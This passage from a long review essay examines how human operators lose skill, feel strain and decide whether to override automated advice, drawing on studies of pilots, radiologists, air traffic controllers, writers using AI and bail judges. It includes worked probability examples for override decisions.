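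For now, the student experiments are better evidence of what happens when the automation goes wrong, and the nuclear experiment is better evidence of what happens when a trained crew faces a plant fault that its automation cannot handle. We can learn little from either about how a professional crew responds when its automation gives wrong advice without any sign of trouble.

Driving researchers also disagree about the effects of automation. Merat and colleagues (2019), in *The Out of the Loop Concept*, noted that people often suggest automation makes drivers less able to intervene, but that there was no concrete evidence for this. Automation frees attention, which drivers may give to the traffic or to a phone. A review of earlier studies, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that drivers of automated cars had poorer situation awareness than manual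 drivers if they were doing something else, but could have better awareness if they had instructions or a reason to watch the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, reported that studies also disagree about whether drivers look away from the road more when partial automation is on.

### Losing the skill

An operator can fully understand a situation and still lack the skill to handle it. Lost awareness may return within seconds or minutes, but a lost skill takes practice to recover. The two need different tests, because an operator who performs badly just after a handover may not have caught up with the situation yet.

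Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking involved in manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

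Automation normally does much of this thinking for pilots. Pilots who did worse at it also tended to have more thoughts unrelated to the flight while the automation was on. Following what the automation does may help pilots maintain these skills, but pilots with weaker skills may also find it harder to follow. The experiment tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how good they were before they spent years with automated cockpits.

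These pilots could still handle the controls, unlike Bainbridge's former experts, but they were less able to work out where the aircraft was or what had gone wrong. Training that only has pilots fly by hand with the map display on would therefore miss the skills that seem to fade most.

Doctors may also become less skilled after using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced software to point out possible growths on the video during colonoscopies. They compared the three months before the centres introduced the software with the three months after. The doctors were experienced and still did some colonoscopies without the software, depending on the date.

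Before AI software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4 per cent in colonoscopies done without AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

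That doesn't establish that the doctors lost skill, because the study was observational and other things could have changed when the software arrived. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

The results with AI are a further reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. If the software helps doctors at all, either they had become worse at finding adenomas even with its help, or their patients had fewer of them. A change in the patients could also explain some of the fall in the detection rate without AI.

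Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to the software pointing out suspicious areas and searched less actively when it was off. Patients would be just as badly off in either case, but a habit of waiting for the software should be easier to reverse than losing the ability to recognise an adenoma.

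## Stress, confidence and disengagement when control is low

An operator can have almost nothing to do and still find the work stressful. In *The Stress of Boredom and Monotony* (1981), the psychologist Richard Thackray reviewed research on dull jobs and found little evidence that monotony alone causes stress. He thought stress was more likely when people doing monotonous work also had to stay highly alert. Someone monitoring a refinery overnight is in this position, because they can't relax and can't make the next alarm come sooner. The students who became distressed while inspecting images of parts were in the same position.

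One proposed cause of operators' strain is a loss of control. Psychologists have studied control and strain at work since the 1970s, though mostly in jobs where no machine was making decisions.

### Demands and control at work

Robert Karasek's demand-control model, from his paper *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (1979), classifies jobs by their demands and by how much control the worker has. Demands include workload and time pressure. Control means being able to decide how to do the work and to use one's skills.

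| | Little say | Much say |
|---|---|---|
| **High demands** | High-strain job | Active job |
| **Low demands** | Passive job | Low-strain job |

Karasek predicted the most strain where demands are high and workers have little control over their work, and surveys of American and Swedish workers fitted the prediction. He expected people in passive jobs, where demands and control are both low, to become less active and learn less.

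An operator who monitors a machine may move between these categories within a minute. The job is passive while the machine works, but when it fails, demands rise sharply and the operator may lack the information or time to influence what happens. An air traffic controller who has to handle more aircraft because a computer now proposes the solutions could have a high-strain job all day.

*Ten Years On* (Häusser, Mojzisch and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 83 studies of the job demand-control model. In large enough samples, workers with higher demands and less control almost always reported worse well-being. The evidence that control protects people from the effects of high demands was much weaker. If the effects of demands and control add up independently, giving operators more control would relieve as much strain on a quiet night as in an emergency, whereas if control is protective, it would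 help most in the emergency.

Most of this research measures both job and strain by questionnaire, and an exhausted worker may describe the same job as more demanding. *Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease* (Kivimäki, Nyberg and colleagues, 2012) partly avoided this problem by following nearly 200,000 European workers over time. Those with high demands and little control were about 23 per cent more likely to develop heart disease, although they may have differed from other workers in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for.

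Control in these studies is also broader than influence over an automated decision. A radiologist may choose when to work and which scans to read first but have no influence over what the software marks.

### Uncontrollable tasks and machine-paced work

Experiments give more direct evidence that a lack of control causes stress. Dickerson and Kemeny (2004), in *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses*, combined 208 laboratory studies that measured cortisol, a stress hormone. Cortisol rose when people had to perform a task and either could not control the outcome or could be judged badly by others. It rose most, and took longest to return to normal, when both were true. A task might be uncontrollable because its time limit was impossible to meet, or because the experimenter told people they were failing however well they did.

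A difficult takeover is much like these tasks, because the operator has to perform, the process may not respond, and colleagues or investigators will judge the result. Quiet monitoring is less similar. The operator is only watching and can usually still intervene, and passive experiences such as watching an upsetting film did not reliably raise cortisol. A brief rise in cortisol is also weak evidence about the effects of months of supervision.

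Early field studies followed workers through whole shifts. In *Social psychological and neuroendocrine stress reactions in highly mechanised work*, Johansson, Aronsson and Lindström (1978) compared two small groups at a Swedish sawmill. One group did repetitive work at the machine's pace, some with only seconds to judge each piece of timber. The other group had more control over their pace. The machine-paced workers excreted more adrenaline, and their levels rose towards the end of the shift.

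The jobs also differed in other ways, including how repetitive they were, so the machine's pace may not have caused the whole difference. Timber grading is more like clearing a queue of automated decisions on benefit claims in an office than like flying a plane at cruising altitude. But the graders made the judgments themselves, whereas the office worker may control neither the pace nor the initial decision.

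### AI and burnout among radiologists

Burnout is a state of exhaustion and detachment caused by prolonged stress at work. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, reported a survey of 6,726 radiologists across China. Among those who regularly used AI to interpret images, 42.9 per cent met the threshold for burnout, compared with 37.3 per cent of those who did not.

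The AI users also read more images, a median of 131 a day against 100 for the others. The researchers weighted the answers to make the groups more alike, which narrowed the gap in burnout to 40.9 per cent of AI users against 38.6 per cent of the others. The AI users still read slightly more images (120 against 112) and worked slightly longer hours, which may explain some of the remaining difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that burnt-out radiologists may also turn to AI for help.

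The survey gives little support to the idea that AI causes burnout by taking away control. It measured control by whether radiologists felt that their opinions were valued at work. Before weighting, 59.7 per cent of AI users felt this way, compared with 52.3 per cent of other radiologists. The two groups gave similar answers about autonomy. Weighting balanced the two groups on both measures, so these answers can't explain the gap in burnout that remained. However, the survey did not measure how much control radiologists felt they had over decisions made with the software.

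Attitudes to AI seemed to matter more. Among radiologists with a low acceptance of AI, those who used it all the time had 2.5 times the odds of burnout of those who rarely or never did, though this estimate is rough (confidence interval 1.3 to 4.7). Among radiologists with a high acceptance, the odds were 1.3 times as high. Having to use an unwelcome tool could contribute to burnout, but burnout could also make people dislike the tool. *Radiology Residents’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Chen, Wu and colleagues, found that trainees with symptoms of burnout were more afraid that AI would replace them and less willing to use it.

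By contrast, a smaller Chinese survey by Deng, Fang and colleagues (2025), *Burnout crisis in Chinese radiology*, found slightly less burnout among radiology staff who had used AI for longer. The correlation was −0.11, so length of use accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in burnout. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, suggest that the two surveys' results may differ partly because their respondents had used AI for different lengths of time. People may find the software less tiring once they are used to it, and those who found it most tiring may have stopped using it or left the job. People answered each survey only once, so neither can show whether AI causes or relieves burnout.

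### When automation makes work easier

Automation often reduces workload. The meta-analysis behind the lumberjack effect found that people tended to report less workload as automation increased. In cancer screening, where most scans are normal, Liu and colleagues cite estimates that AI could cut radiologists' workload by 40 to 90 per cent. The savings are less clear outside screening. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which AI shortened the time radiologists spent on normal chest X-rays but could lengthen it for abnormal ones.

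Parikh and Lexa describe a review of 48 studies of AI in medical imaging. About two-thirds of the studies that measured time reported that AI saved time, but a pooled analysis of the comparable studies found no significant reduction. Parikh and Lexa think AI may make radiologists' work more stressful even if it reduces their workload, because they would spend the whole day on difficult scans if software dealt with all the normal ones.

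AI may relieve more strain when it takes over paperwork and leaves decisions to people. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, studied 263 American clinicians who began using software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. After 30 days, the proportion with burnout had fallen from 52 to 39 per cent. The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes. But Karasek's model would predict this result, because the software reduced the demands on clinicians while they still made the medical decisions.

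### Confidence in oneself, the machine and the decision

Operators can be confident in their own skill, in the machine, or in the decision the two reach together. A trainee radiologist may doubt their reading but trust the software, and so feel sure of the result. An experienced radiologist may trust both and feel unsure only when the two disagree. Self-confidence helps predict when operators choose manual control.

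Confidence in the joint decision can rise without accuracy improving. Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right. A reviewer corrects five of the ten errors but also overrides five correct answers, so the total is still 90. The reviewer may nevertheless be more confident in these decisions because somebody has checked them.

Self-confidence can also change while skill stays the same. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment in which Rémi Sanchez (ONERA and Aix-Marseille University) and his colleagues had people do a perceptual task with a partner they believed to be either another person or a machine trained to perform as well as a person. Participants were less confident in their decisions when they thought the partner was a machine, even when they were right.

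*Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022) reports an earlier version of the dot-cloud experiment by Vantrepotte's team. When the machine displayed its confidence, people had a stronger sense of agency, were more confident in the decision, got better results and found the machine more acceptable. They also had a stronger sense of agency and more confidence when the machine made the choice.

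The extra confidence may have come from better information rather than from agency. The display gave a score for each direction, so people choosing for themselves could see which one the machine rated best.

The 2023 follow-up varied the machine's reliability. On average, people rated their confidence in their own performance at 5.87 out of 8 when they chose for themselves, and their confidence in the machine's performance at 5.41 when it chose. Confidence in the machine rose from 4.98 with the least reliable version to 5.80 with the most reliable, while people's confidence in their own choices changed much less. With the most reliable machine, the two ratings did not differ significantly.

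Intentional binding followed the opposite pattern and was strongest with the least reliable machine. Vantrepotte and colleagues explain that agency is about who caused an outcome, while confidence is about whether the decision was right. An operator can therefore feel fully responsible for a decision while suspecting it was wrong.

People rated the machine as more useful when it displayed its confidence, with an average score of 58.8 against 54.0 without the display, although it was equally accurate either way. The higher rating was reasonable, since people who chose for themselves were right 82 per cent of the time with the display and 79 per cent without it.

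### Motivation after working with generative AI

Writing with generative AI can turn an author into a kind of supervisor. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write one story alone and another the next day with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working with it. Some worked with ChatGPT throughout, some planned the story and let ChatGPT write it, and others let ChatGPT do everything and only accepted or rejected the results.

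On the second day, the students who only approved the AI's work were less satisfied than the other groups. They rated the flexibility of the process 4.31 out of 7 on average, down from 5.10 when they had written alone. In their written reflections, they expressed less pride in their stories, and one described feeling "super removed from the content of the story". They saved no more time than the others, and their stories declined in quality relative to those of students who worked with ChatGPT throughout.

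The evidence on satisfaction is weaker than these comparisons suggest. The change in flexibility from the first day to the second did not differ significantly between the groups. The students were also told not to contribute ideas, an instruction few employers would give a writer. A benefits officer who reviews automated decisions may never have expected the work to be self-expression, and so may have less pride to lose.

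Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) found in *Made in the Image of the Creator?* that people reported less intrinsic motivation, or interest in the work for its own sake, for creative work done with AI than for work done without it (an average of 4.08 against 4.93). They also cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which people who had used AI lost more motivation and became more bored afterwards than people who had worked unaided.

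People can feel less ownership of their work without feeling less agency over their decisions. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people prepared for a professional task by studying a case file, with or without AI. Those with AI prepared better but found the work no less effortful. They felt about as much agency over their decisions as people without AI, but less ownership of the work. Lower ownership may affect what people do later. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people felt less ownership of goals that an AI had written for them, and those who felt less ownership were less likely to start acting on their goals.

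Other research finds that AI increases motivation. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites experiments and reviews in which students became more motivated when learning with AI. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to greater engagement among employees, partly because they found their work more meaningful. In a survey of 541 employees, *Dual pathways of generative AI use* found that those who used AI more were less sure of their role but more confident about taking on a wider one. These differences may depend on what is left for the person to do. A student who asks AI for an explanation and then solves the problem is still taking part, unlike one who only approves a story the AI has written.

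### Less effort, wandering thoughts and deferring

Operators who feel they have little influence might put in less effort, then let their minds wander, and eventually accept whatever the machine decides. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, propose a longer process in which people hand over small decisions without noticing, find it increasingly hard to take them back, and may come to prefer the arrangement. They describe the evidence they build on as "convergent rather than conclusive".

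The best evidence concerns effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. People did better with AI help, but then did worse without it and gave up more often. Because the trials were randomised, the help probably caused the loss of persistence. The proposed explanation is that people had come to expect immediate answers, which could happen without their feeling less in control.

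Reduced effort can also be a sensible response to how AI changes the work. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues report an experiment with professional illustrators in which AI improved the work quickly at first but made further effort much less worthwhile. An illustrator who stops early for this reason may care about the result as much as before.

It is harder to show that a loss of control reduces effort. In an experiment in *Borrowed or kept?* (2026), people who reasoned for themselves before using AI later reasoned better without it than people who adopted the AI's answers directly. But the first group had also worked longer and tried harder, and the experiment did not measure how much autonomy people felt. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (2026) surveyed 589 people three times and found that dependent and autonomous uses of AI were associated differently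 with motivation. These results are correlational and concern how well people believed they could think, not how well they did.

Researchers have studied effort and mind-wandering together, but mostly in tasks without a machine to defer to. In Schwartzman and colleagues' online attention task, students who reported more motivation had smaller increases in mind-wandering. The idea that mind-wandering then leads people to defer to a machine is largely an inference. People testing Claude Code stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but the published figures do not include a measure of their attention, so mind-wandering may not be the reason.

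Deferring to the software could also come before disengagement. Parikh and Lexa describe radiologists who write an explanation into their report when they reject a finding from the software, which slows them down and causes resentment. Agreeing takes less work, so a busy radiologist might start by deferring on doubtful cases while still paying full attention, and only later stop looking closely at the scans.

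## How operators decide whether to override

Operators who are paying attention will sometimes disagree with an automated output. They then have to decide whether to believe the machine or themselves.

### A rule for overriding

Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong, *W* the loss from accepting a wrong output and *C* the loss from overriding a correct one. Accepting the output loses *p* × *W* on average, and overriding it loses (1 − *p*) × *C*. Overriding is therefore the better choice when

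*p* > *C* / (*C* + *W*)

If accepting a wrong output is as bad as overriding a correct one, the operator should override only when the output is more likely to be wrong than right. If accepting a wrong output is nine times as bad, the operator should override whenever the chance of error is above 10 per cent. This rule assumes that an override corrects the error. If the operator's replacement might also be wrong, overriding is worth less.

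The hard part is estimating *p*. For example, an aid might answer yes or no and be right 95 per cent of the time. The operator also judges each case, and disagrees with the aid in 80 per cent of the cases where the aid is wrong and 20 per cent of the cases where it is right. In 1,000 cases, the aid makes 50 errors, and the operator disagrees with 40 of them, but also with 190 of the 950 correct answers. The aid is therefore wrong in only 40 of the 230 disagreements, or about 17 per cent.

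An operator who has lost track of the situation is less able to tell when the system is wrong. The second column below shows the results if the operator disagrees with 60 per cent of the system's wrong answers and 40 per cent of its correct ones.

| In 1,000 cases | Good awareness | Poor awareness |
|---|---|---|
| **Disagreements when the aid is wrong** | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| **Disagreements when the aid is right** | 190 of 950 | 380 of 950 |
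| **Chance that the aid is wrong after a disagreement** | 17% | 7% |
| **Overriding is worthwhile if *W* is more than** | 4.75 × *C* | 12.7 × *C* |

If a missed override is ten times as bad as a wrong one, the operator with good awareness should override after a disagreement and the one with poor awareness should not. Someone who defers more after long monitoring may therefore be sensibly allowing for their own poor awareness. But an operator who doesn't realise their awareness has declined may keep overriding at every disagreement, and will then make twice as many wrong overrides and catch fewer errors.

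If the two errors are equally bad, neither operator should override on a disagreement alone. An operator with good awareness who did so every time would be right in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 95 per cent if they always accepted the aid's answers. To justify an override, the operator needs evidence more than 19 times as likely to appear when the aid is wrong as when it is right. A controller who sees that a recommended heading would send an aircraft into a third one may have evidence that strong, but a vague feeling that something is off is much weaker evidence.

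The figures of 80 and 20 per cent also assume that the operator is right equally often whether the aid is right or wrong. But the same cases may mislead both, as when a tumour is too faint for either the software or the radiologist to see. Suppose the operator is still right in 800 of the 1,000 cases, but in only 25 of the 50 that the aid gets wrong. The operator then disagrees with 25 wrong answers and 175 correct ones, so the chance that the aid is wrong when they disagree falls to 12.5 per cent. Operators who see the aid's answer before forming their own view may also drift towards it, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right.

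### Trust and self-confidence

Operators rarely know any of these numbers. They may instead compare how much they trust the machine with how confident they are in themselves. Lee and Moray studied this comparison with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which people could run by hand or through automatic controllers. Lee's 1992 University of Illinois dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments with the plant.

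In the first experiment, faults changed people's trust in the controllers, with each fault's effect spread over several trials. The second experiment compared trust and self-confidence with how much people used the automation. A statistical model combining both with each person's general bias towards manual or automatic control accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in their use of the three controllers. Results were similar in the third experiment, which used different faults. In the fourth, people checked the controllers more often when they trusted them less.

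Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, a dissertation on air traffic control, summarises this and later research as showing that people tend to use automation when they trust it more than themselves, and to take over when they trust themselves more.

The model's figures don't show how much trust and self-confidence matter on their own, because they include each person's bias. The model also covers repeated trials by the same people, and someone who ran the plant by hand in one trial may do so in the next out of habit. Comparing trust with self-confidence is still sensible, since it gives operators a rough idea of whether they or the automation are more likely to be right, but it leaves out the losses *W* and *C*. A pilot may reasonably trust a warning system less than their own eyes and still obey it, because ignoring a real warning could kill everyone on board.

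Trust alone doesn't determine whether operators rely on automation. Lee and See's research review, *Trust in automation*, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as an action that also depends on other things. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

Lee and See distinguish three ways trust can fail to match what a machine can do. It is poorly calibrated if it is too high or too low for the machine's ability. It lacks specificity if it covers the whole machine without distinguishing between its functions. It has poor resolution if it barely changes when the machine's ability changes a lot. A radiologist who trusts software equally on clear and blurred scans may have the right amount of trust on average but will still override the wrong outputs. The radiologist needs to learn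 which scans the software handles badly.

Low trust can also sustain itself. An operator who takes manual control often can't find out what the automation would have done, so they get little evidence that it has improved.

### False alarms and misses

False alarms and misses can both reduce an operator's trust in an alarm system. False alarms mainly reduce what human-factors researchers call compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds. Misses mainly reduce reliance, which is getting on with other work while the alarm is silent.

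An operator who learns how an alarm system behaves should be sceptical of its alarms if most of them are false, and of its silence if it often misses faults. For example, in 1,000 periods of plant operation, ten might include a fault. One alarm detects all ten faults but also sounds in 99 of the normal periods, so only 10 of its 109 alarms are real. Another never sounds falsely but detects only five of the faults, so five of its 995 silent periods include a fault.

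Accepting an alarm means responding to it, and overriding it means ignoring it. About 91 per cent of the first system's alarms are false, but by the rule above, the operator should still respond to them if ignoring a real fault would do more than about ten times as much harm as responding needlessly. Operators who ignore an alarm because it is usually false may be estimating *p* correctly but giving too little weight to *C*.

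The effects on compliance and reliance can overlap, since an operator who has stopped believing a system's alarms may also doubt that the absence of an alarm means there is no fault. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, because an operator usually finds out quickly that an alarm was false but may never learn about a missed fault that caused no visible harm.

Skilled operators can sometimes cope with many false alarms. Westin cites a study in which air traffic controllers kept using a conflict-detection aid much as before even though 45 per cent of its alerts were false. They anticipated conflicts and compared the alerts with the raw data, so safety did not suffer. These controllers had another source of information and enough time to consult it. Without those, an operator has to obey or ignore an alert without checking it.

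### Losing confidence after an algorithm errs

People can reject a machine's judgment after seeing its mistakes, even if they make bigger mistakes themselves. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments on this. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

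Some participants first saw feedback on 15 of the model's predictions, some on 15 of their own, and some on both. The rest saw no feedback. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten students. On average, the model would have earned them $1.78 and their own predictions $1.38.

In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Most people who saw both the model's results and their own had seen the model do better. In the first experiment, the model's predictions were off by 23 percentile points on average and people's own by 27. In two others, where people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, the model's error was about half as large as theirs, but seeing its results still made them less likely to bet on it.

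Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing it err, but seeing human predictions err didn't consistently lower their confidence in those. Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, since people may have expected a sophisticated model to miss by less than 23 points. But it didn't justify preferring the human predictions, which missed by more. Participants who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in it and in the human, yet most still bet on the human.

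These participants had to choose between the model and the human before seeing either prediction. That choice is more like switching off an automated system than rejecting one of its outputs. An operator who dislikes a system in general might still accept a particular recommendation that looks right.

### When people prefer an algorithm

Other experiments have found the opposite preference. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph. They then told everyone that the answer might be 163 pounds, which was one pound too low, and let them revise their estimates. Some participants read that this advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment.

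Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second.

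People also gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than from other people in two further tasks, predicting the chart positions of songs (0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for people) and predicting how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 and 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics to guess the result of the attraction experiment, the academics on average expected people to prefer human advice.

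These results fit Dietvorst and colleagues' findings better than the two titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, people in the earlier experiments who had seen no results chose the model more often than the human. The preference changed after people saw the model err. In the weight, song and attraction experiments, people never learned how accurate the algorithm was. They were also comparing two outside sources of advice, rather than choosing between the algorithm and their own judgment. In a further experiment, the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was people's own estimates. Experienced professionals also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made the professionals less accurate.

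Many operators meet all three of those conditions. They have seen the machine make mistakes, the alternative is their own judgment, and they are experts. The experiments therefore give more reason to expect aversion from an experienced doctor than from someone guessing a stranger's weight.

Jackson Lu and colleagues set out to reconcile the two papers, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. Their meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they thought that it was more capable than a human and that the decision did not need to be tailored to an individual. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

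On this account, a plant operator might welcome software that detects leaks, while a doctor might resist software that recommends treatments because each patient seems different. This resistance depends on what people believe, so a doctor might reject good advice because they wrongly think a standard case is unusual.

Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covered 76,142 participants in experiments on how consumers respond to AI. It found a smaller average aversion, 0.21 standard deviations, which depended strongly on context. According to the project's web page, *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, effects were smaller in more realistic studies. Consumers choosing between a human and an AI service also aren't responsible for the result in the way operators are, so these averages are a poor guide to how often operators will override.

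### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Westin describes an experiment that comes closer to an operator's actual decision. Sixteen experienced air traffic controllers first worked through short simulated scenarios by hand, each with two aircraft on course to come too close together. Two weeks later, they faced the same conflicts with what they believed was an automated system recommending solutions.

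The system was actually replaying solutions from the first session. Half were the controller's own, and half were a colleague's different but workable solutions. The researchers had rotated the scenarios and renamed the entry and exit points, and the controllers later said they hadn't recognised their own solutions. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one.

The controllers accepted 75.0 per cent of their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of their colleagues', so they rejected about a quarter of the solutions they had once chosen themselves. TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* reports that they rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. Westin's later dissertation gives the number as 64, which agrees with its acceptance rates.

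Every recommendation would have kept the aircraft apart, so these were wrong overrides, though not necessarily foolish ones. The researchers had told the controllers that the system's solution would always work but might not be the best one, and had encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. A controller with time to work out another safe solution lost little by rejecting the system's. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of recommendations in heavy traffic but only 57.0 per cent in light traffic, when it was easier to find an alternative. Westin suggests a more worrying reason for the difference, that busy controllers didn't fully evaluate what they were accepting.

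Controllers may have rejected the replays because they don't solve the same conflict the same way each time. Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015), in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, tested this with five experienced controllers and nine trainees. Each solved the same disguised conflict four times. Eleven of the 14 were fairly consistent about whether to steer one aircraft in front of the other or behind it. But eight moved one aircraft first twice and the other first twice. Only three usually chose the same aircraft and turned it in the same direction.

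If the controllers in the original experiment varied as much, many of the replays would not have matched what they wanted to do that day. A controller who picks each aircraft half the time has an even chance of preferring a different one from last time. Inconsistency could easily explain why controllers rejected one in four recommendations, although a controller who would have moved the other aircraft might still accept the recommendation.

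Controllers may also dislike advice, either from machines or from anyone. This might explain some of the rejections, but it can't explain why they accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', since they thought both came from the same system. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tried to separate a dislike of machines from a dislike of advice in general. They told five controllers that some recommendations came from a human controller and others from automation. The controllers rejected only one of the 20 recommendations, so the experiment couldn't show whether the source mattered.

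In the questionnaires, these controllers rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. Some also said they had accepted recommendations they disagreed with. A high acceptance rate may therefore hide disagreements that operators didn't think were worth acting on.

A later experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden suggests that people accept advice that matches their preferences, whether or not it copies their past solutions. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues compared advice based on each controller's own solutions, advice based on the group's solutions, and advice from an algorithm that looked for an optimal answer. Controllers agreed with the optimal advice more than with advice based on their own solutions in one Italian scenario,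 but less in one Swedish scenario.

The optimal advice differed between the two countries, and controllers tended to respond better to advice that kept aircraft about as far apart as they preferred. Giving them more information about the intended distance did not significantly increase acceptance overall. Showing controllers the system's target distance can also reveal that they would have chosen a different one.

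### Overriding to regain control

According to the proposed causal chain, an operator who feels little control may disengage and accept every automated decision, or may interfere to regain some control. Unless the chain specifies when each will happen, it could explain almost any pattern of overrides.

Dietvorst and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that people want control. In one of their experiments, 354 people chose between betting on the model's predictions and another participant's. They were more likely to choose the model than people in the first experiment, who chose between the model and their own predictions. People may dislike giving up a decision to a machine, but they also tend to be overconfident in their own judgment, which would produce the same result. The two groups were in separate experiments, too, so other differences might have contributed.

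The same experiment shows that a wish for control can't fully explain algorithm aversion. Participants who had seen the model's results were still less likely to choose it over another person's predictions, even though neither choice let them make the predictions themselves.

People also differ in how much they like to work by hand. Lee found that individual biases helped predict when people would use the plant's automatic controllers, even after accounting for trust and self-confidence. These biases corresponded to people's general attitudes to automation. They might include a wish for control, but enjoying manual work or disliking computers would have much the same effect.

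The experiment with 16 controllers varied their formal authority. The system either needed the controller's approval to carry out a solution or carried it out after 15 seconds unless the controller rejected it. If people override to regain control, they might have rejected more solutions when the system could act without them, but the researchers found no difference. This was a weak test, because controllers usually responded within about six seconds, so the system rarely acted alone. Controllers rejected more solutions in light traffic, when they had more time to do the work themselves. This could reflect a desire for control, but they also had more time to find a solution they thought was better.

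*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* examines whether people accept an algorithm more readily when they can adjust its forecasts.

A more direct test would reduce some people's control over a task while keeping the machine's accuracy and everyone's information, time and practice the same. If losing control makes people override more, they should reject more of both the correct and the incorrect outputs, because wanting control doesn't help them tell the two apart. Researchers would also need to measure trust, since people who have just lost control to a machine might override it because they trust it less.

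## Overrides of correct automation: field data and accidents

Nobody has run that experiment on working judges, social workers or pilots, but court files, hotline records and radar tracks show how they respond to automated advice when the consequences are real. It is hard, though, to find out whether the advice was right.

### Bail judges and a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 of these decisions, made by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from details such as age, past convictions and pending charges, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12 per cent of its release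 recommendations and 54 per cent of its detention recommendations, or 18 per cent of all recommendations.

By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial ("misconduct" in the study). This gives a clear standard for judging their overrides, but two problems remain. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier may still override it, only because they want to release more or fewer people. And when a judge detains someone, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released.

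Angelova and colleagues dealt with the first problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, they compare the misconduct rate among those defendants with the rate among the 80 per cent who have the lowest risk scores. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in leniency would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

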